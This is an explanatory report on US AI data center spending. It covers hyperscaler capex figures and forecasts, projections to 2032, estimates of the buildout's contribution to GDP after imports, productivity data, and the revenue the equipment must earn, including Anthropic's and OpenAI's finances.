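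Wachter and Wachter do not adjust for inflation because they consider 8–12% over three years small compared with the growth in spending. That is reasonable for the series as a whole, but the 8–12% is general inflation, and the prices of scarce components may have risen much faster. Chips also improve, so a dollar may buy more computing even as server prices rise. For both reasons, capex is a poor measure of computing capacity, though it is a better measure of how much money companies have put at risk.

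### The five-firm series

The table gives Wachter and Wachter's figures as published, without the correction for fiscal years.

| Billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Total as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | n/a |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
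| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Spending was flat in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, and rose sharply in 2024. The shares of GDP are approximate because the companies' totals include data centers they build abroad.

In the last three rows, the 2025 figures come from company accounts, and the 2026 figures come mostly from guidance, meaning what a company tells investors it expects to spend. No company had given a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's spending from signed contracts, leases yet to begin and recent growth.

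Some of those estimates are rough. The one for Oracle is based on capex staying at about 75% of revenue, which gives roughly $68 billion for fiscal year 2027 and $85–95 billion for the next. The calendar 2027 figure takes half of each, which comes to about $80 billion, but the stated result is about $105 billion. The error is only 2% of the five-firm total, but the 2027 row is clearly a judgment about where spending is heading.

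### The October 2026 results

In late October, four of the five companies reported results for July to September. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with Yicai's figure for Microsoft's spending. Microsoft's growth rate can be calculated from the other three firms' rates and the total.

| Billions of dollars | Spent, Q3 2026 | Change from Q3 2025 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
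|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | +84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Comparing the $45.2 billion in Microsoft's row with the $19.4 billion in its cash flow statement a year earlier would give a misleading growth rate of 133%, because the two figures define spending differently.

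The companies' spending guidance rose by about 13% between January and October, so they had underestimated their own spending, though some of the increase came from higher component prices. In the latest change, Microsoft cut its figure from $175 billion to $170 billion, which it attributed to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers.

The October guidance plus Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle gives a five-firm total of $785–805 billion for 2026, up from their $755 billion in June. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data company FactSet that was also close to $800 billion but included finance leases and customer prepayments.

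The final figure for 2026 could be higher. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. Alphabet's guidance implies $63–73 billion of that, Meta's implies $49–59 billion, and Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion. That would leave Amazon about $42 billion, little more than half of what it spent in the third quarter, and such a sudden cut is unlikely. Amazon's guidance refers to "cash CapEx", while Fitzgerald includes its finance leases, so the total on his measure could well pass $740 billion.

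The companies have not given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion for the four is likely, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Wachter and Wachter's estimates for the same four firms add up to $985 billion. The agreement between the two forecasts is limited evidence that they are accurate, because both extrapolate from the same companies' recent spending and public statements. Reaching $1 trillion would require 37% growth from the middle of the October range, well below the current growth rate.

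### A projection to 2032

Company guidance covers about a year, but Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated US spending on AI data centers through 2032 in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September. He started from the cost of a single site and scaled it up to the capacity that developers plan to build. Capacity is usually expressed as electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW.

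His typical campus for training AI draws 200 MW. The building costs about $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure another $0.4 billion. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the electricity, which leaves 167 MW for computing. That is enough for about 1,170 racks, each of which holds 72 of Nvidia's AI chips and costs around $4 million. With networking, storage and other equipment, the computing hardware comes to $5.6 billion. The campus costs $8.2 billion in all, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

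Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana provides a partial check on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that buildings and power cost $13 billion per gigawatt. His March draft put the project's cost at around $30 billion for 2 GW, or $15 billion per gigawatt. The two figures are close if the $30 billion excludes chips, as it presumably does.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers will complete 183 GW of data center capacity by 2032 and a further 118 GW afterwards. He says a 200 MW campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 average homes. At that rate, 183 GW would use as much as about 156 million households, more than the country has.

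Multiplying 183 GW by $41 billion per gigawatt gives $7.5 trillion, which is $2.8 trillion less than Van Nieuwerburgh's total of $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032. Part of the difference is money that developers will spend before 2033 on the 118 GW they finish later. Rising costs probably explain much of the rest. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that the cost of a campus rises by about 4% a year, according to Xu Chao's *史上最大投资潮*, a Chinese report on his interview with a Brookings podcast. At that rate, a gigawatt would cost about $54 billion by 2032.

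Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63% of GDP on average. Different assumptions about economic growth don't change the percentage much. According to Xu, Van Nieuwerburgh puts it at about 3.5% if GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, and around 3% if AI lifts real growth to 4%.

The estimate is much more sensitive to assumptions about construction. In March the same method gave $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP, assuming 200 GW of new capacity at a constant price. Barber (2026), in *America's Next Great Buildout*, mentions another version with a total closer to $9 trillion.

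Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that the AI buildout would be larger, relative to the economy, than any earlier major American infrastructure boom. His estimates for those booms changed between drafts.

| Average investment per year, share of US GDP | March 2026 draft | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | n/a | 0.66% |
| Railroads | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | 1.1% |
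| Telecommunications and fiber | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

Some of the changes come from different dates. The March draft uses 1865 to 1890 for the railroad boom, while the later version starts it in 1870. AI ranks first and railroads second in both columns, but AI's lead grew from 17% to 65% in six months, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

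The comparison also sets planned AI spending against actual spending in earlier booms. AI spending so far is at about the level of the largest past booms. The five firms' capex was around 1.2% of GDP in 2025, similar to the averages for highways and telecommunications, and the forecast for 2026 is slightly above the average for railroads. However, spending in a single year of a boom can be well above the boom's average. Wachter and Wachter put telecommunications investment at about 1.5% of GDP at its peak.

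Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, whereas a railroad embankment could carry trains for generations. Spending on AI will therefore leave less usable infrastructure after 20 years than the same share of GDP spent on railroads, unless companies keep replacing the chips.

### Krugman's objection, and what has been built

On October 29, 2026, the economist Paul Krugman cited this projection and predicted, "This will not happen." In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (2026), he argues that public hostility and a shortage of money will force developers to postpone or cancel many of the announced projects.

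He notes that the tech giants could pay for the early phase of the buildout from profits, but it now depends increasingly on borrowing. He thinks AI developers will struggle to earn enough to justify their spending, partly because cheaper Chinese models are good enough for many customers. Lenders also seem to have doubts. The price of insurance against default has risen sharply since the summer for several AI companies, most of all CoreWeave, and Oracle is also under strain.

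Krugman also points to public opposition, citing polls in which most Americans oppose data centers near their homes and almost as many oppose them anywhere in the country. Officials have repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline to power Project Jupiter, Oracle's large data center in New Mexico. New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centers. Krugman does not expect either obstacle to stop AI investment completely, but he expects both to slow it greatly. He would welcome that because he thinks a gradual slowdown would do less damage than a crash.

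The October results gave little sign of a slowdown at the four largest spenders. Their capex rose 22% in one quarter, and guidance from Amazon and Alphabet points to further increases. Microsoft's small cut came from late deliveries rather than a lack of money. Krugman's evidence from the loan market mostly concerns weaker companies, and Oracle accounts for only about 8% of the five-firm total.

The giants have less of their own cash left to spend, however. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Over the previous 12 months, the four firms had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capex to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. They can keep spending at this level for some time, but they will need outside money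 to go far beyond it, which Krugman expects to cause trouble.

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032 would require the five firms, or others, to spend far more than they do now. The five firms' capex comes to roughly $1.2 trillion for 2025 and 2026 together, which leaves about $9.1 trillion for the following six years, or $1.5 trillion a year. To reach that total, spending would have to grow by about 19% a year, to $2.2 trillion in 2032. That is far slower than recent growth, but six years is a long time to sustain it. The comparison is rough because the five-firm total includes foreign and non-AI spending and leaves out other builders.

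If spending instead stayed at $800 billion a year, the total through 2032 would be about $6 trillion, or 58% of the projection. If it rose to Wachter and Wachter's $1,090 billion in 2027 and then stopped growing, the total would be about $7.8 trillion, or 75% of the projection. Krugman would be right about the projection in both cases, even though spending would not have collapsed.

Construction data are another reason for caution about the later years. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put existing US data center capacity at about 50 GW, including ordinary data centers, with another 36 GW under construction. Finishing everything under construction would supply about a fifth of the 183 GW. Most of the rest existed only as plans in early 2026, and lenders and local governments can stop a project most easily before construction begins.

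OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is already operating while developers add more buildings, according to Barber, and Yicai reports that Microsoft added 24 data centers in one quarter. But meeting the projection would require the country to add an average of 23 GW, nearly half of its existing capacity, every year for eight years.

The evidence so far supports continued growth in 2027 more strongly than Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of 183 GW by 2032. Krugman's prediction is hard to score because he doesn't say how much construction will be lost or by when. If developers completed 120 GW by 2032, they would fall a third short of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate but still more than triple the country's early 2026 capacity.

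## How much the spending has added to output so far

By the autumn of 2026, US spending on data centers and the computing and communications equipment inside them was running at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimates that this buildout has made the economy only about 0.3% larger than it would otherwise be. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he attributes the small effect mainly to imports. Yet other economists, and Furman himself a year earlier, have published figures that seem to show AI accounting for nearly all of US growth.

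### From a purchase to GDP

A new data center counts toward GDP as investment, minus any imported equipment. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". This subtraction only removes goods that another line has already added, so it does not mean that imports shrink the economy.

Suppose a company building a data center spends $75 on foreign servers and $25 on American builders and electricians. Investment rises by $100, imports by $75, and GDP by $25.

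It is easy to count only one of the two entries. Counting only the investment gives $100, four times too much. Kommersant counted only the imports in November, when it reported that imports of AI equipment had cut US growth by 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026. The purchases behind those imports had raised other components of GDP. The economist Menzie Chinn found in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to that quarter's growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

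The example also shows how the project's effect on the level of GDP can differ from its effect on growth. If the company spends another $100 in the second year, GDP is again $25 higher than it would be without the project. It was also $25 higher the year before, so the project adds nothing to growth. If spending then drops to $60, with the same share going abroad, GDP is still $15 higher than without the project, but the project lowers that year's growth by $10.

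Chips enter GDP once, as investment, when a company buys them. The computing they supply afterwards is a separate product, and how it counts depends on the customer. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives several examples. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription is consumption, a foreign firm's rental of an American cloud server is an export, and a training run that OpenAI pays for on Amazon's servers is investment in research. A carmaker's AI subscription is an intermediate input, like the tires it buys, so it counts toward GDP only through the value of the cars.

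Carpinelli and her co-authors at the Bank of Italy think these services could soon add as much to GDP as the investment has. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and power supply. Cloud companies quote $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent one, and running it costs about $0.2 million, so a fully used rack pays for itself in around a year. That may be too optimistic, since large customers negotiate lower prices, and the economists had no data on how much computing goes to final users and how much to other businesses. GDP also doesn't subtract wear, so some of the added output would only cover replacing worn-out chips.

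### Furman's simulation

Furman estimated the effect of the buildout by running a model of the American economy with and without the extra spending on data centers and comparing the results. The model, FRB/US, has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. The Federal Reserve's staff have used it for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996.

Extra spending is spending above the 2015–2022 trend, since companies would have bought some computers anyway. By this measure the boom began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, with import shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction.

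In the model, GDP is about 0.3% higher in that quarter than it would have been without the boom, and unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points lower. The GDP figure is close to the 0.33% implied by the $100 example (one-fourth of 1.3%), so two further effects must have roughly canceled out. Builders and electricians spend their extra income, which raises output, while the Fed responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which reduces investment elsewhere, especially in housing.

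Including the stock market boom raises the effect to about 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 points of unemployment. People whose shares have risen in value tend to spend more, and seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US listed companies since ChatGPT's release. The stock market part of the estimate could be too low. Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) cites work by Bigot and Espic, published by the Bank of France, that attributes about half of 2025's 2% growth in consumption to rising share prices. That would be roughly 0.7% of GDP in a single year, though it covers all shares, not only those that rose because of AI.

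The result depends most on the import share, which is uncertain. Federal Reserve staff calculate in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026) that imports equaled almost 100% of US spending on high-tech equipment in 2025, or about 60% after subtracting exports. Furman thinks the share for the buildout could be above 75%, which would make the buildout's effect on output even smaller.

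He also assumes that the Fed sets interest rates as it usually does, and that people form expectations from past data instead of looking ahead to what AI might do. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so it estimates how the spending affected demand and cannot show whether the technology works.

If the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the rate Furman expects by the end of 2026, its effect on GDP reaches about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect reaches about 0.7%.

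If the boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth in the model is about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after. That would be unpleasant but nothing like a recession. Furman does not treat this as settled, because the model basically assumes that a bust is a boom in reverse, only faster.

Chinn reaches a similar answer with a simpler calculation. Less investment would also mean fewer imports, so the effects on GDP would largely offset each other, and the main damage would come from falling share prices. He uses an estimate that people spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar they lose in share wealth. A $3 trillion fall in the market would then cut consumption by about $80 billion, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. He warns that a disorderly fall would also create uncertainty, which would reduce spending further.

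Earlier investment booms give some reason to expect worse. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, found that growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average after such booms in several countries. Other things went wrong in some of those episodes, so the end of the boom may not explain the whole slowdown.

### Where "nearly all of US growth" comes from

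The most widely repeated figure is that AI produced 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. It comes from Furman's post on X on September 27, 2025, which Lichtenberg (2025) reported for Fortune in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth. Without those categories, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

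The categories behind the 92% figure include office laptops and accounting software as well as AI servers. People often omit this when they repeat the number. CCIA, a trade association for the computer and communications industry, attributes the 92% to the "data center buildout" in one place and to equipment and software in another.

Furman also said at the time that the economy would probably not have stalled without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. He guessed that growth in other sectors might have made up about half of what AI contributed.

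The 92% figure is not adjusted for imports. In the data available then, growth averaged 1.6% over the two quarters, so 92% of that was about 1.5 percentage points. Carpinelli and her colleagues subtracted technology imports and got almost 0.3 points in the first quarter and 0.6 in the second, or about 28% of growth in the same half-year. They put the share at around 20% for the first nine months of 2025, though their quarterly numbers work out closer to 15%.

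*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives revised growth rates of 0.1% and 4% for the first two quarters of 2025, an average of about 2%. If equipment and software still contributed 1.5 points, their share of growth falls from 92% to roughly 73%, before any adjustment for imports.

AI's share of growth is even more misleading for late 2025, because total growth was small. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in his March draft that AI infrastructure had accounted for "essentially all" US growth in the fourth quarter. An article from Columbia Business School, where he teaches, quotes him making a stronger claim: "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

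Brown's revised figure for growth in that quarter is 0.2%. When growth is that low, almost any expanding industry can account for all of it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, estimates the contribution from spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers. This spending added 0.75 percentage points to the quarter's growth before subtracting imports and only 0.14 after, according to the note's estimates as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

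Subtracting 0.14 points from growth of 0.2% leaves the economy barely growing, but not in recession. A recession also normally means a broad decline lasting more than a few months, and growth was 2.1% in the next quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh's remark therefore holds only if the money spent on imported servers would otherwise have supported American output and nothing would have replaced the domestic part of the spending.

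At the other extreme, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. He argues that most of the equipment is imported. Other calculations that subtract imports still find a sizable contribution in some periods. Soto and colleagues estimate it at 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026. ING, a Dutch bank, attributes 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment on a broad definition, 44% on a narrower one and 36% after subtracting imports.

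Much of the difference comes from software, which both of those estimates include. American companies write much of their software in the United States, so subtracting imports removes little of it, but a lot of that software is unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues also count only part of the computer imports, because some computers go to consumers. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed way to identify AI investment in the national accounts.

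The main estimates answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Estimate | What it measures | Imports subtracted? | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (Furman's 2025 post) | Share of growth, first half of 2025 | No | Technology investment stays flat and nothing replaces it |
| "Essentially all" (Van Nieuwerburgh) | Share of growth, Q4 2025 | No adjustment mentioned | AI investment stays flat and nothing replaces it |
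| 15–20% (Carpinelli and colleagues) | Share of growth, first nine months of 2025 | Yes | Technology investment and imports stay flat |
| 0.14 points (Soto and colleagues) | Contribution to growth, Q4 2025 | Partly | AI-related investment and imports stay flat |
| 0.3% (Furman) | Level of GDP, Q3 2026 | Yes | Spending follows its 2015–2022 trend, and interest rates and other sectors adjust |

Furman's newer estimate, a gain of 0.3% over a little more than two years, works out to about 0.14 percentage points of growth a year, or 0.27 including the effect of share prices. Growth averaged about 2.2% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. On these numbers, the AI boom accounts for roughly an eighth of growth, and about half of that contribution came through share prices.

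But official statistics may miss some of AI's contribution. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia. If a chip enters the country at its full retail price, the import figure includes Nvidia's design work and profit, which GDP should count as American. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that GDP is understated when the accounts don't fully record that income as an export of services. Goldman analysts estimated in 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to US output since 2022, or 0.7% of GDP, and that official GDP captured only $45 billion of it (Fortune, 2025).

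### The fall in other investment

While AI investment rose sharply, the rest of private investment shrank. By Furman's figures, private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs, spending on factories fell 22%, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell 13%. The main exception was spending on power, which rose 6%, and some of that was probably for data centers.

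Housing has been weak too. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers and related equipment rose at 37.4%. Rainey says data centers "squeezed out home building".

This could happen in at least two ways. AI companies borrow heavily, which can push up interest rates for everyone, and they compete with other businesses for workers and materials. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks this competition matters more now. He points to reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and to computer prices, which rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. He is not sure that AI caused most of the past year's rise of about 1 percentage point in the ten-year Treasury rate, as many economists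 believe.

Some of the fall would have happened without AI, so it would be a mistake to subtract the entire 0.7% of GDP from AI's contribution. Federal subsidies set off a wave of semiconductor factory building after 2022, and construction tends to drop after such a wave. Deportations have also reduced the number of construction workers, as Baker notes. But the fall is more than half the size of the 1.3% rise in data center spending, and imported equipment probably accounts for less of it. If AI caused even half of the fall, the loss of American output elsewhere could be as large as the direct gain from the buildout. Furman's simulation allows for higher interest rates, but he does not list shortages of electricians or building materials among the effects it includes, so 0.3% may be somewhat too high.

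### Productivity in 2026

BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose without an increase in hours worked.

One quarter is weak evidence, though, and the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%, close to its average of 2.2% a year since 1947. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, but late 2019 was three years before ChatGPT came out.

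Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year, which is probably the figure that best supports the view that AI is already having a large effect. Profits per unit of output rose 18.7% in the same sector, so a few very profitable technology companies may account for some of the productivity gain. Productivity in manufacturing fell slightly.

If AI were behind the improvement in productivity, the improvement should appear first in industries where people can use AI for much of their work. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence, but they had not found one by July 2026. They say the economy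 is in a "buildout phase".

Furman sees small signs of a productivity gain "if you squint", but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted US production of AI services grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, and argue that conventional statistics miss most of this growth. This is a serious criticism of GDP as a measure of AI's output, but growth in AI production does not necessarily mean that the rest of the economy can produce more with it. Past technologies often took years to raise productivity after the investment began.

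Pouring concrete for a data center adds as much to GDP as pouring the same concrete for a stadium, whether or not the servers ever do anything useful, so the construction itself cannot be evidence that AI will transform the economy. Construction adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. To lift US growth from 2% to 5% a year by building data centers, with three-quarters of the money going abroad, the extra spending would have to rise by 12% of GDP every year, and within nine years it would exceed the entire economy. Even if American factories made every chip, it would have to rise by 3% of GDP each year, which is more than the country's total spending on data centers and their equipment today.

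## The revenue needed to repay the spending

Building a data center adds to economic output, but the company that paid for it also needs customers. The equipment the five hyperscalers bought from 2024 to 2026 will have to earn roughly $365–467 billion in 2027, before the cost of electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers, together took in about $27 billion from July to September 2026, or $108 billion a year at that pace.

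### What the equipment has to earn

Suppose a company buys $100 of servers that will be worth $75 a year later. It could have earned 15% elsewhere, so it wants $115 at the end of the year. Selling the servers would bring in $75, so the servers must earn the other $40 during the year. Of that, $25 replaces the lost value and $15 is the return.

Economists call the $40 the user cost of capital:

user cost = (required return + depreciation rate) × value of the equipment

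Wachter and Wachter derive the same condition by assuming that firms keep buying equipment until the last dollar only just pays for itself.

The five firms' capex was $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. If equipment loses no value in the year of purchase and a quarter of its remaining value in each later year, which is roughly a four-year life, then at the end of 2026 the 2024 purchases will be worth $127 billion, the 2025 purchases $286 billion and the 2026 purchases the full $755 billion, for a total of about $1,170 billion. To cover 25% depreciation and a 15% return, the equipment has to earn 40% of that total in the following year, or about $467 billion.

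If the equipment lasts seven years, it loses a seventh of its value each year. It is worth more at the end of 2026 than it would be with a shorter life, about $1,250 billion, but needs to earn only about $365 billion.

| Required return | Three-year life | Four-year life | Seven-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $481 billion | $409 billion | $303 billion |
| 15% | $536 billion | $467 billion | $365 billion |
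| 20% | $592 billion | $526 billion | $428 billion |

The 15% is a reasonable assumption. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charged AI-related companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. If the benchmark is 4%, those loans cost about 10%. Shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders because shareholders lose their money first.

The $467 billion figure applies a chip's four-year life to all the capex, but about a third of the cost of an AI data center goes to buildings, power and other parts that last longer. If those parts last 25 years and the rest lasts four, the revenue needed falls to about $400 billion. Some of the capex is also unrelated to AI. Counting only spending above its 2022 level, with a four-year life for all of it, gives about $324 billion.

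Other adjustments raise the figure. Companies usually spread the cost of a server evenly over its life in their accounts, and doing so over four years brings the required revenue to $514 billion. Electricity and maintenance would add around $60 billion for the five firms, based on Carpinelli and her colleagues' figures for a rack of Nvidia chips, which put annual running costs at about 4% of the installed price.

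The revenue needed also grows with each year of construction. If the five firms spend $1,090 billion in 2027, as Wachter and Wachter estimate, their equipment will have to earn about $790 billion in 2028, assuming it lasts four years. Revenue that looked sufficient for the 2026 stock of equipment would then fall well short.

### How long chips keep their value

A chip can lose most of its value while still working. Suppose that three years from now a new rack does three times as much computing for the same price. Nobody would pay more than a third of the original price for the old rack, and they would pay less if it used more electricity for the same amount of computing. Falling to a third of the original price over three years is a loss of about 31% a year, slightly faster than the four-year assumption implies.

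The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. He said Nvidia's products run on a cycle of two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

The companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. Alphabet assumes six. The argument for a longer life is that a chip too slow to train the newest model can still be used to answer users' questions or run smaller models.

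Rental prices in 2026 favor the longer estimates, because customers who pay extra for short-term computing will rent almost any chip that works. Anthropic says in its stock market filing that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's bill for short-term computing at $5 billion in one quarter.

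The rents in Carpinelli and her colleagues' paper support the same conclusion. On the four-year assumption, the rack of Nvidia chips they consider needs to earn about $2 million a year to cover its costs, including running costs. Rents could fall by more than two-thirds from the lowest price in the paper before a fully used rack failed to cover those costs.

But these prices reflect a shortage. Anthropic expects to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open, and other buyers presumably plan to do the same. Chips could therefore lose value quickly just when the equipment bought in 2026 is supposed to be generating revenue. This matters to lenders because private loans to AI-related companies last 4.7 years on average, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who also report that investors have doubts about the long-term value of data centers as collateral.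 A four-year life is a sensible middle assumption, though nobody has yet seen how chips bought at this scale hold their value in a glut.

### What the AI developers earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, so its finances are much clearer than OpenAI's. The table combines Nolan's figures with those in her earlier article, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

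| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 | −13% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders, and non-cash charitable contributions. Without those contributions, which came to $2 billion in the third quarter, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

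Most of the much larger losses in the headlines come from a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge made up $94 billion of that loss. Anthropic had borrowed by issuing convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to hand over, and it recorded that increase as a loss even though no money left the company. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company has spent very little, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

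OpenAI is smaller and loses far more on its operations. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times what it was a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, and investors covered the difference.

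Press reports often give a "run rate" instead of annual revenue. A run rate is revenue from a recent month or quarter projected over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what the company earned in the past year. Anthropic's run rate was above $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026 and a run rate of around $70 billion by December.

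The best available figure for the whole industry's revenue is a run rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. $200 billion is 43% of the $467 billion the hyperscalers' equipment has to earn, and 55% of the $365 billion.

### How two companies can count the same sale

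Including cloud revenue makes the comparison more favorable. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon's AWS alone took in $46 billion. At an annual rate the market is $672 billion, which would easily cover the requirement if it all came from AI, but much of that money has little to do with AI.

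Adding cloud revenue to AI developers' revenue also counts some money twice. Suppose a bank pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace. Amazon keeps a $20 commission, and Anthropic pays Amazon another $40 for the servers that run the model. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and Amazon reports $60, but the bank paid only $100. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The two groups of companies now overlap as well, since Anthropic has entered the top ten cloud infrastructure companies (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*) while remaining one of the biggest customers of the companies above it.

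The two developers also report marketplace sales differently. Anthropic would record the bank's full $100 and treat the commission as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. News reports in the autumn gave OpenAI's run rate as both $50 billion and $70 billion because the higher figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method.

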